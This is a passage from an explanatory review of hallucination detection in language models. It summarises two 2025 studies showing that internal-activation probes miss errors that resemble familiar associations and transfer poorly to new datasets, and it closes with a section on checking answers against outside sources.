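The main doubt about this approach is whether the activations distinguish truth from falsehood at all. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that they mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. A model may complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is right for the first and wrong for the second. Both answers draw on the same strong association between the name and the city. If the model has learned little about a person, it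 guesses a birthplace without such an association.

The researchers tested this on two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 12,293 factual prompts. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

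They then trained detectors on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with one kind of error at a time. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
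| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The best internal-state detector clearly outperformed token probability on associated errors, so the activations carry some information that the output lacks. But its AUROC of 0.63 to 0.69 is too low to rely on. These errors are also more common on subjects that users are more likely to ask about. They made up 14% of LLaMA's answers, and nearly 30% of its errors, on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, compared with 1% of its answers on the least viewed subjects.

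The researchers counted an error as associated only if it depended strongly on the subject's name, which partly explains why associated errors resemble right answers. The activations at the last token are better evidence of the similarity because the sorting did not use them directly. In those activations, associated errors also overlapped with right answers, while unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

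Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. One version of LLaMA was trained to refuse 1,000 questions with unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions with unassociated errors. Another version, trained the same way on associated errors, refused only 33% of new questions with associated errors. The first version also refused 28% of the questions with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on familiar subjects.

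Internal-state detectors also transfer poorly. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, studied RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, summarise documents or turn structured data into text. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses and about half of the others. A rule that flags every data-to-text response, regardless of content, had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on activations and attention, had an AUROC of 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. Much of its apparent success may therefore come from recognising the type of task.

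The researchers then applied detectors that had been successful on RAGTruth to SQuAD, the set of questions about Wikipedia articles:

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA, a small neural network | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| Classifier on sparse features | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |

All four fell close to chance. This failure is more serious than outdated rescaling, which preserves the original ranking. Semantic entropy avoids this risk because it has no weights to fit to labelled answers, though its threshold may still need adjusting. The main results of both studies come from open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model.

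### Checking against outside sources

Cheang and colleagues conclude that detectors need outside evidence, such as retrieved documents or a separate fact-checker. This evidence can contradict the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, no matter how confident the model is or how familiar the association between Obama and Chicago is.

Such a check can also fail if the source lacks the fact or states it incorrectly, and the earlier experiments with misleading passages show how readily a model can repeat what it reads. Supplying a correct document before the model answers does not guarantee a correct answer. Dubanowska and colleagues note that models sometimes overlook the relevant passage or override it with what they learned in training.
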